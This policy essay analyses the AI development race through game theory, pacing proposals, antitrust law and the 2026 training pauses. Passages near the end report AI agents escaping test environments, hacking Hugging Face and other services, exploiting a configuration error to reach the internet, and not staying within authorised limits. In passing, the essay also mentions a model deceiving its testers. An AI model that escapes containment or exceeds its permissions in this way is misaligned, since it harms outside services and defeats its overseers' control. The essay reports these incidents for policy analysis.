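The payoffs are different for a developer that fears what its own racing might cause. Suppose racing alone is worth only 3, because hurrying adds to the danger, while joint restraint is worth 4. Swapping these two payoffs turns the game into a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, while any of them can catch a hare alone.

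| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A now does best by copying B. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so A should hold back if p is above two thirds. To hold back, A needs good evidence about B's intentions, not a penalty for racing. An inspection or a public commitment might provide that evidence.

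Having more rivals makes it harder to slow down. Suppose one developer racing is enough to undo the benefit of everyone else holding back. A developer with a single rival that is 80 percent likely to hold back should hold back too. With two such rivals deciding independently, the chance that both hold back is only 64 percent, so the developer should race.

In both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, a developer that is sure its rival will race should race too. To end the race, people who see a prisoner's dilemma should want enforcement, while people who see a stag hunt may be content with transparency. Which game developers are in could depend on what they believe. In the Leuven game, for example, greater fear of losing control turned a race into a stag hunt.

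### Is racing in the racer's own interest?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the prisoner's dilemma as a description of AI. They argue that racing is bad even for the likely winner, because it makes several catastrophes more likely:

- AI with unintended goals takes control.
- Whoever controls the AI uses it to dominate everyone else.
- A state that fears losing the race starts a war to prevent it.
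- A series of disruptions weakens societies until they collapse.
- People hand over more and more decisions to AI under competitive pressure, until they can't take them back.

These dangers depend on different assumptions, so somebody who dismisses one has little reason to dismiss the others. Small increases can also add up. If each of the five had an independent probability of 3 percent in a calm market and 6 percent in a race, the chance of at least one would rise from 14 to 27 percent. (The numbers are invented.)

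Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner could dominate the losers. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible and think a state can influence its opponent through deterrence and cooperation. A state that holds back if its opponent does, and races only if the opponent is certain to race, is behaving like a player in a stag hunt.

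Their argument works better for states than for companies. A government has to count a war or a social collapse as a loss to its own country, whereas a company's accounts would include only a small part of the damage. Executives would suffer in a global catastrophe like everyone else, but that gives them a reason to hold back only if doing so makes the catastrophe less likely. In Tan's model it doesn't, because the rival deploys an equally dangerous system.

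### How promises to stop became conditional

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. A typical condition might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Keeping the promise would turn a race into a joint project when the race was most dangerous. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough to deserve help, and it doesn't appear to have announced that any was.

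By 2025, OpenAI's policy treated a rival's behaviour as a possible reason to relax its own rules, reflecting the claim that restraint makes little difference once a rival has gone ahead. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for models whose dangerous capabilities reach the "High" level, and during development too for those that reach the "Critical" level. But if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says "we may adjust our requirements", provided, among other conditions, that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

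Anthropic's pledge changed in stages:

| Version of the scaling policy | Promise | Exception or condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with safety procedures | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe is imminent |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Don't train or deploy without the required safeguards | Anthropic might lower them if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection |
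| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause without adequate safeguards | Delay depends on whether Anthropic has a significant lead |

In version 2.0, Anthropic justified the exception by saying that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It also promised to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to act. In version 3.0, it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the world could become less safe.

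A significant lead is a sensible condition for pausing, because a company that is far ahead can stop for a while and still be ahead. But American developers are so close together that this condition may rarely be met.

These exceptions could also trigger one another. If several developers have a clause like OpenAI's, a single careless release gives all of them a reason to weaken their safeguards. The clauses let a company weaken its safeguards when a rival does, but don't require it to strengthen them when rivals strengthen theirs.

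### What a conditional commitment needs

A developer could instead promise to slow down if its rivals do. For others to rely on such a promise, it needs four things:

- A trigger: an event that everyone can recognise, such as a model reaching a set score on an agreed test.
- Verification: a way for rivals or outsiders to check that each developer has kept its word. In a stag hunt, this can raise confidence above the necessary two thirds.
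- A deadline: a date or period that fixes when the obligation starts and ends. OpenAI's 20 percent promise was hard to judge because it had no yearly schedule.
- A penalty or a law: a cost for breaking the promise that is larger than the gain. In a prisoner's dilemma, the other three are useless without it.

### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' petition of July 2026, was signed by senior leaders of competing companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Amodei. They asked the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

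The signatories wanted the ability to slow down later but didn't ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague, possibly because the government had spent the previous two months restricting frontier models with few clear rules.

The letter contains none of the four parts of a working commitment, though it asks for help in developing some of them. It may still have been useful. John Schulman, by then chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge means that people agree, know that the others agree, and know that the others know it. This can be enough to change what players do in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma,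 where each player already knew that everyone would prefer joint restraint.

The companies' replies were less reassuring than the signatures. According to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea of pacing, Meta declined to comment, and Google didn't immediately respond.

That September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a more specific appeal. It urged frontier developers to jointly negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", set it up immediately and let third parties verify it, but it left the terms to the developers.

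### Amodei's three steps and five principles

In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps that don't have to happen strictly in order:

1. Frontier developers let in embedded evaluators.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

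He uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm that they are, while training continues. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic committed only to embedded evaluators, the easiest step for a developer to take alone. Evaluators can check whether a developer is keeping to a limit on how fast it develops AI, but they don't set that limit. Developers need government support to agree on limits, partly because competitors may need an antitrust waiver to do so.

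His November proposal is closer to a complete commitment. It consists of five principles for federal law:

1. Risk assessment: developers assess each model's dangers, starting before they train it.
2. Testing and auditing: government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, with the power to stop unsafe ones.
3. Embedded evaluators: every frontier developer has to give them access like an employee's.
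4. A speed limit: a new frontier model can't help build its successors for 60 to 90 days.
5. Pacing: the authorities can block training or deployment if a model passes set limits and its safeguards haven't improved to match.

The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with less and less human involvement. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares the waiting period to "a control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction. People would have time to study each model before it contributed to the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Because the law would apply to every American developer, none would fall behind another by obeying it.

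According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei wants a law because one company can endanger the public by breaking its voluntary promises. For China, which an American law can't bind, he relies on tighter export controls.

Some critics think Amodei's plan gives officials too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei doesn't say how to keep regulators in check, and that rules for companies with large legal teams will let them shut out competitors. Others think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026).

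### OpenAI's limits and perplexity

In May 2023, OpenAI suggested an agreement to limit the yearly growth of AI capability in *Governance of superintelligence*. OpenAI imagined that an international agency, similar to the one that inspects nuclear sites, would enforce it.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to measure such a limit. Developers would agree not to exceed a certain level of capability until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, and further limits would follow. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Eight days later, Altman and Greg Brockman added that society should limit how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence, even if it does what its developers intend, because people may be unable to control something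 they can't understand.

Pachocki's main measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are short pieces of words or code, and gives each possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score is better. A score of L means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−L), which is how the percentages below follow from the scores (assuming natural logarithms, as is usual):

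| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.82 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further major capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

*OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives OpenAI's scores from tests on the company's own code. Small improvements in prediction have accompanied large changes in what models can do. Pachocki doesn't know which capabilities will appear in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, and he didn't propose that range as the limit.

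A limit based on perplexity has an advantage over one based on computing power, since developers keep finding ways to get better models from the same chips. But Mint's *Explained* sets out serious weaknesses that Pachocki himself lists. Developers test on different data, the score doesn't correspond to any particular task, and nobody knows how low it can go. The score also doesn't capture improvements made after the first stage of training, including the step-by-step reasoning behind recent progress.

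That last weakness could defeat the purpose of a limit. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed GPT-5.2, despite its added abilities in reasoning and acting as an agent. Developers who reached such a limit would also have a reason to put more effort into the kinds of training it doesn't count. OpenAI wants to use other tests alongside perplexity, which would help if those tests measured the finished model.

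Some companies' models can be compared. Microsoft tested its model on OpenAI's data with OpenAI's permission, and both companies divide text into tokens the same way. Other developers would need a shared test that they couldn't train on and that an outsider could run.

OpenAI complains that it has to make safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". This is the problem in a stag hunt, and OpenAI took a small but real step towards solving it by publishing its scores. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki named no first limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would check. Altman calls the broader plan a "high-level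 idea" and says its details will matter a lot.

### Which proposal could bind anyone?

| Proposal | Trigger | Verification | Deadline | Penalty or law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | None | Asks for tools | None | None |
| Amodei's three steps | None fixed | Embedded evaluators | None | Mostly left to governments |
| Amodei's five principles | A new frontier model, or one that passes set limits | Official or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | A wait of 60 to 90 days for the speed limit | Federal law, with power to block models |
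| OpenAI's limits | Successive capability thresholds, not yet set | Not settled | None | Not settled |

Amodei's five principles are the only proposal with all four parts, at least in outline, but they bind nobody until Congress passes them. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* says the new Democratic majority in Congress improves the chances of a law, though Trump could veto it. Anthropic has been careful about what it promises investors. According to Mowshowitz, its stock market filing says that its call to pace frontier development "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

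## Does antitrust law stop developers from slowing down together?

Until Congress passes a law on pacing, frontier developers could try to agree on limits among themselves. Antitrust law, which protects competition between companies, might make such an agreement illegal. In his September essay, Amodei therefore asked the US government to help the developers talk, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

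### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court applies the law only to unreasonable restraints. The section also covers only agreements, so a developer may slow down by itself for any reason, including that it has seen a rival slow down.

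The law firm Holland & Knight explains that courts judge agreements between competitors in two ways:

- Automatic illegality, which lawyers call "per se" illegality, applies to price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up markets, and agreements whose only purpose is to restrict output. The court doesn't examine their effects, and good motives rarely help.
- The rule of reason applies to most other agreements. The plaintiff has to show substantial harm to competition. The companies can answer with a benefit to competition, and the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved it.

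In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected safety as a defence for restricting competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from competing on price because it thought low bids would lead to careless and dangerous work. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not allow the argument that competition itself is harmful. Anyone who defends a joint slowdown by saying that competition makes AI developers cut corners is making much the same argument.

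The doctrine of ancillary restraints offers a better defence. It covers restrictions that are secondary to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary for it. For example, two developers that build a shared laboratory for dangerous tests may have to agree on when each will use it, which could delay a release. A court would judge that delay under the rule of reason, as part of the project. The doctrine does not cover an agreement only to delay releases, because the restriction serves no joint project.

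David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks this doctrine protects agreements that prevent a catastrophe. According to Clubic, he argues that such agreements increase output. That counts as a benefit to competition, so his argument avoids the engineers' problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing developers produce 100 units a year with a 10 percent yearly risk of a catastrophe that ends the industry, while paced developers produce 80 units with a 1 percent risk. Over ten years, expected output is about 586 units with racing and 757 with pacing. But if the yearly risk from racing is 2 percent, racing produces more than pacing, about 896 units. A judge would have to decide how likely a catastrophe is, and experts disagree widely about that.

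### Three agreements of rising risk

| Agreement | Likely treatment | What makes it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident data | Lawful if the data are technical | Revealing launch plans, or shutting out rivals |
| Common testing standards | Rule of reason | Standards that keep competitors out, or that nobody may exceed |
| Joint limit on capability or training | Possibly automatic illegality | No joint project that needs the limit |

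Antitrust law poses the least difficulty when developers share data about incidents. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers this a useful guide for AI developers that want to warn each other about a model's weaknesses or about criminals misusing it. A 2015 law also exempts the sharing of cyber threat information from antitrust liability, but it was due to expire on December 11, 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House of Representatives voted to extend it to 2035 as part of the annual defense bill, but that the bill was stalled in the Senate. The law would probably cover a report of how an agent broke into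 another company's systems, but a report that a model had deceived its testers is less clearly about cybersecurity.

Even sharing can harm competition if some companies are excluded. *The “Safety” Cartel*, an article in the newsletter aicentral, describes Project Glasswing, a consortium in which Anthropic gives members exclusive access to a version of its Mythos model to look for security flaws. The article cites an April analysis arguing that the arrangement could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

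Testing standards carry more legal risk because whoever writes the test helps decide which models reach the market. In the 1980s, a maker of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, packed a standards meeting with new members who voted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used safety code. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the company could be liable under antitrust law. AI developers could agree on a test that suits their own models or costs more than a small rival can afford. A standard is legally safer if outsiders help write it and each company still decides when to release its own models.

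A joint limit on capability or training is the riskiest of the three. Holland & Knight warn that a court could see it as an output restriction, and that a safety justification probably wouldn't save a limit that had no other purpose. They contrast a promise to slow down together with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that developers had made trouble for themselves by what they said, and that they could have proposed common safety protocols that slowed releases only as a consequence.

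Changing the wording may not be enough, though. In a prisoner's dilemma, a joint limit works only if developers can check on each other and punish whoever breaks it. Monitoring and punishment would make the arrangement look more like a cartel, and if the agreement were illegal, an American court wouldn't enforce it. Even a conditional commitment could count as an agreement in court if one developer offers to pause when its rivals do and they accept. The FTC has also acted against companies that merely invited a competitor to collude.

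### Guidance that nobody has replaced

In December 2024, the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the agencies' guidelines on collaboration between competitors. aicentral reports that the Trump administration opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and stopped taking comments in May, but had issued none by July. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, had said in March that the government wanted to make its guidance clearer (Eichelberger, 2026, *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says*). Antitrust experts were still asking for guidance in November.

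Bringing back the old guidelines would not ensure that all the leading developers could legally agree to slow down. The guidelines generally protected collaborations among companies with no more than 20 percent of the market, and research collaborations if at least three comparable independent efforts remained. The International Center for Law & Economics has suggested a 25 percent threshold for research. An agreement among all the leading developers would fail all of these tests, and the guidelines never protected agreements that were automatically illegal.

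The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also gives some protection. Congress passed it for research in 1984 and extended it to production in 1993. Courts must judge the joint ventures it covers under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government, a successful plaintiff can collect only actual damages rather than the usual triple damages. However, the Act doesn't cover agreements that restrict the partners' other research, unless the restriction is needed to protect trade secrets. The Act could therefore cover a shared safety laboratory, but not a promise by each partner to train less capable models outside the venture. A 2004 amendment extended the protection to organisations that set standards, but not to the companies that take part in them.

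### The lawsuit of September 2026

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down, mostly on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and the heads of the other three endorsed it. The plaintiffs argue that subscribers would get less for their money as a result. They say that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which echoes the Supreme Court's answer to the engineers.

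Damages could be large. If, for example, 20 million subscribers each lost $1 of value a month, a year's losses would total $240 million, which a court would triple to $720 million.

The plaintiffs may find it hard to prove any agreement. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required antitrust plaintiffs to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by several companies isn't enough. Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to pace, but his specific promise that day was to let in embedded evaluators, which doesn't slow development. The plaintiffs also cite the employees' July petition, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), but that petition asked governments for help, and American law largely protects companies that jointly lobby the government. The plaintiffs say they don't object to requests for regulation or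 an exemption, or to a company slowing down alone.

They would also have to show that the alleged agreement made AI products worse than they would otherwise have been. OpenAI had paused some of its training in August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, so it had its own reasons for slowing down before Amodei wrote anything.

Private talks would be better evidence than public posts. That September, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Such talks are legal if they stay on safety, but the plaintiffs could demand records of them if the case goes far enough. The companies had not responded to the allegations by September 19, the day after the filing.

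### A narrow waiver or a cartel?

Supporters of a waiver point to the burden of legal uncertainty. Clubic notes that an investigation can take years and require millions of pages of documents even if it finds nothing wrong. A company's lawyers might reasonably advise against a meeting that could lead to one. Roger Alford, a former deputy head of the antitrust division, thinks developers want an exemption because they don't want to slow down alone while their rivals continue at full speed.

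Most antitrust officials who have spoken about it think existing law is enough. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under Biden, says the law doesn't prohibit genuine collaboration on safety, so developers don't need an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, has invited developers to bring him their concerns and is considering an update to the 2014 guidance. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was more hostile. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said in remarks quoted by Mondaq.

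Independent experts mostly agree that a special exemption is unnecessary. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a group of antitrust specialists largely rejected an exemption but thought guidance would help. One of them worried about asking officials to trade competition against safety, because that could bring many other social goals into antitrust decisions. These answers are more reassuring for developers that want to share test results than for those that want to limit training. Kanter's "legitimate collaboration" doesn't obviously include a joint slowdown, and he says AI companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products.

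Others see the waiver as a pretext for building a cartel, including David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. In the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for a waiver "a ruse", though they also propose a way to hold safety talks in the meantime. The French developer Mistral says some established companies want regulation that favours them over competitors, according to The Indian Express.

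The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the economic case in the most detail. It argues that developers are losing money because each has to spend heavily to keep up with the others, and that if they all slowed down, they could spend less without fear of a rival overtaking them. The article also compares embedded evaluators to the published freight rates that American railways once lobbied for. Published rates stopped members of the railway cartel from secretly undercutting one another, and evaluators could similarly catch a developer that broke a private deal.

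This objection has merit, because a safety agreement and a cartel need the same kind of verification and bring their members some of the same benefits. It doesn't show that the developers are insincere, since a company can profit from a policy that is also good for everyone. One way to tell the two apart is by what the developers do with the money they save. Members of a cartel would keep it as profit, but the government could require developers to spend it on safety research as a condition of any waiver. The government could also reserve the right to end the waiver, and could let small companies join on equal terms.

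Congress has shown little interest in an antitrust exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow one for AI companies in the defense bill earlier in 2026. But by late September, Senator Josh Hawley was saying "No to the antitrust exemption" and proposing to make developers liable for harm instead, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. At the start of December, lawmakers were still negotiating the defense bill and concentrating on chip exports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also describes changes to the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on advanced AI. The changes concern state laws, incident reports and audits of AI that improves itself. Binding legal limits would make an exemption less necessary, because companies that obey the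 same law haven't made an agreement with each other.

### How European carmakers agreed on less

US permission to coordinate wouldn't protect developers in Europe, because EU law separately bans agreements that restrict competition. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million (about $1 billion) for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, which they were able to do. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the others. Among other things, the three companies had coordinated the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid.

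The Commission objected to only part of their cooperation. It did not object to a standard filler neck for the tank or to discussions about the quality of the fluid. For AI, this suggests that developers could agree on a minimum set of tests but could not agree to do no more than the minimum. Alford has raised a similar possibility under American law, where an agreement to hold back safety measures could count as fixing a product's quality.

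The carmakers agreed to make their products dirtier than necessary, while AI developers would presumably claim that slowing down makes theirs safer. EU law can exempt an agreement that brings progress and gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, provided it restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition. A limit that covered every leading developer might not meet the last condition unless they still competed on price and usefulness.

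### Law, uncertainty or unwillingness?

Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to private agreements that limit capability or training, the kind that would do most to ease the race. For shared incident data and open testing standards, the larger problem is uncertainty about the law. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Altman seems to agree, since he said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin.

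Developers could reduce the uncertainty by sending the Justice Department a written plan and asking for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to sue. The letter wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, but it might influence a court. Five days after Amodei's essay, Woodward said that no developer had asked for a meeting. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October 7 AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption. A detailed plan would be a better sign than an exemption request that they were ready to slow down.

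Antitrust law also can't explain why developers do so little on their own. Anthropic could lengthen its 14-day wait before using new models for research without anyone's permission. If it doesn't because it fears losing its lead, an antitrust waiver would help only if its rivals then agreed to wait too.

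## Would less competition lower all the risky choices at once?

Nobody has seen how frontier developers behave without close rivals. The closest thing to a test came in the second half of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their work while Google kept releasing models.

### Half a year of pauses

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let the work resume one project at a time.

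On August 7, OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach "Critical", the highest danger level in its safety framework. It paused some work on Astra but still planned to release it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that this may be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing down a model specifically because of cyber concerns. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

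Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also temporarily paused some advanced training. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on September 3, the day after Nolan's article, according to AFP.

Later that month, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and some found ways to reach the live internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the faults the agents had used, blocked internet access and resumed training on October 1. OpenAI also shelved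 GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Anthropic's last and longest delay was to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to at least January. It wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The delay doesn't affect any model already on sale. Separately, Anthropic's main limit on release that year was to give only selected partners access to a version of Mythos. It also adopted its experimental 14-day wait for new models.

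All these pauses were short or partial. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and it continued other work during both. It released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, which is close to the average gap between its major releases in late 2025. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably slowed OpenAI down, but only to about its usual pace.

### What rivals and customers did

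OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17. Both went into its work assistant, coding tool and developer service that day, according to Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026). OpenAI also published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that day, so this time the safety information wasn't late. In it, OpenAI rates both models Critical for cybersecurity and GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports.

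Google announced Gemini 4 Neon the next day (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). It was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. The timing suggests that both companies were competing for the market, though Google can't have built Neon in response to a launch one day earlier.

Prices suggest the same. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which matches Google's promotional price for Gemini 4 Carbon. But Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Neon* reports that Google gave only selected organisations access to Argon, its most powerful Gemini 4 model, and planned to do the same with a version of Neon for cybersecurity.

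There is little evidence that customers left the companies that slowed down. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the talk of pacing in September worried some startups that depend on the two companies. In late November, Mowshowitz collected enthusiastic comments about Neon, including a suggestion to let it criticise code written with Anthropic's Opus. But someone who follows that suggestion is using both products, and a handful of comments isn't evidence about market share. By early December, customers also couldn't have left because of Anthropic's latest delay, since it concerned a model they couldn't have bought yet.

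| Choice | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| More autonomous agents | Cut off internet access in training, but sold new models for coding and computer use | Introduced a 14-day wait before new models do capability research | Sold Neon for long tasks with many tools |
| Thinner safety testing | Expanded monitoring and tested its defences | Took extra time for security and alignment | Claimed the same protections for Neon as for Carbon |
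| Earlier deployment | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, then released GPT-6.2 | Kept its current models on sale | Released four models in about seven weeks, one of them to selected organisations |
| Resistance to pausing | Paused for two weeks, then for 11 days | Paused some training, then delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | Apparently didn't pause |

OpenAI and Anthropic improved most in testing and in their willingness to pause, but neither pulled back as much from selling agents. Google's testing is hard to judge, because we can't tell from a claim about protections how long anyone tested them.

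### Restraint while the pressure continued

Competition hadn't eased when these events happened, so they don't show what less competition would do. Instead, the work had come to look more dangerous. OpenAI paused after incidents, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger can make firms slow down even if their rivals are as close as before.

Anthropic's November delay is different because, according to Amodei, no incident or credible fear of one prompted it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic had little reason to think that its main American rivals were slowing down. Their heads had endorsed a slower pace in September, which might have reduced the pressure on Anthropic, but OpenAI and Google both released new models in the two weeks before it announced the delay.

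Berkowitz (2026) suggests another motive in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*: putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it didn't choose. David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show they only wanted regulation that favoured them. Anthropic's delay partly meets that challenge, whatever its motive.

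The pauses disprove the strongest claim about competition, that no developer can stop alone. They don't show how much longer the companies would have stopped if their rivals had stopped too. The best clue is the gap between Anthropic's 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. If that gap is typical, competition makes pauses much shorter but doesn't prevent them. But the longer wait is only one company's stated preference about one kind of delay, and Anthropic might choose a shorter one if it could decide for everyone and had to bear the consequences.

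### Did governments ease the race?

After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Reuters reported that the next exchange was due by November. In his essay at the end of that month, Amodei welcomed the hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it doesn't make either side slow down. By early December, the dialogue had apparently produced no agreement on speed.

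The day after the announcement, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. He may have been talking partly to voters before the midterm elections, but his remarks would have given a Chinese official little reason to expect American restraint.

On the day of the second remark, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan uses his model of three labs to predict that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by going faster. Audits can still reduce risk by making labs put more effort into safety. If testing improves over the next year while releases continue at the same rate, that would show that better testing doesn't require a slower race. OpenAI and Google both released new models in the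 seven weeks after the signing, which fits Gan's prediction, but seven weeks is too short to prove much.

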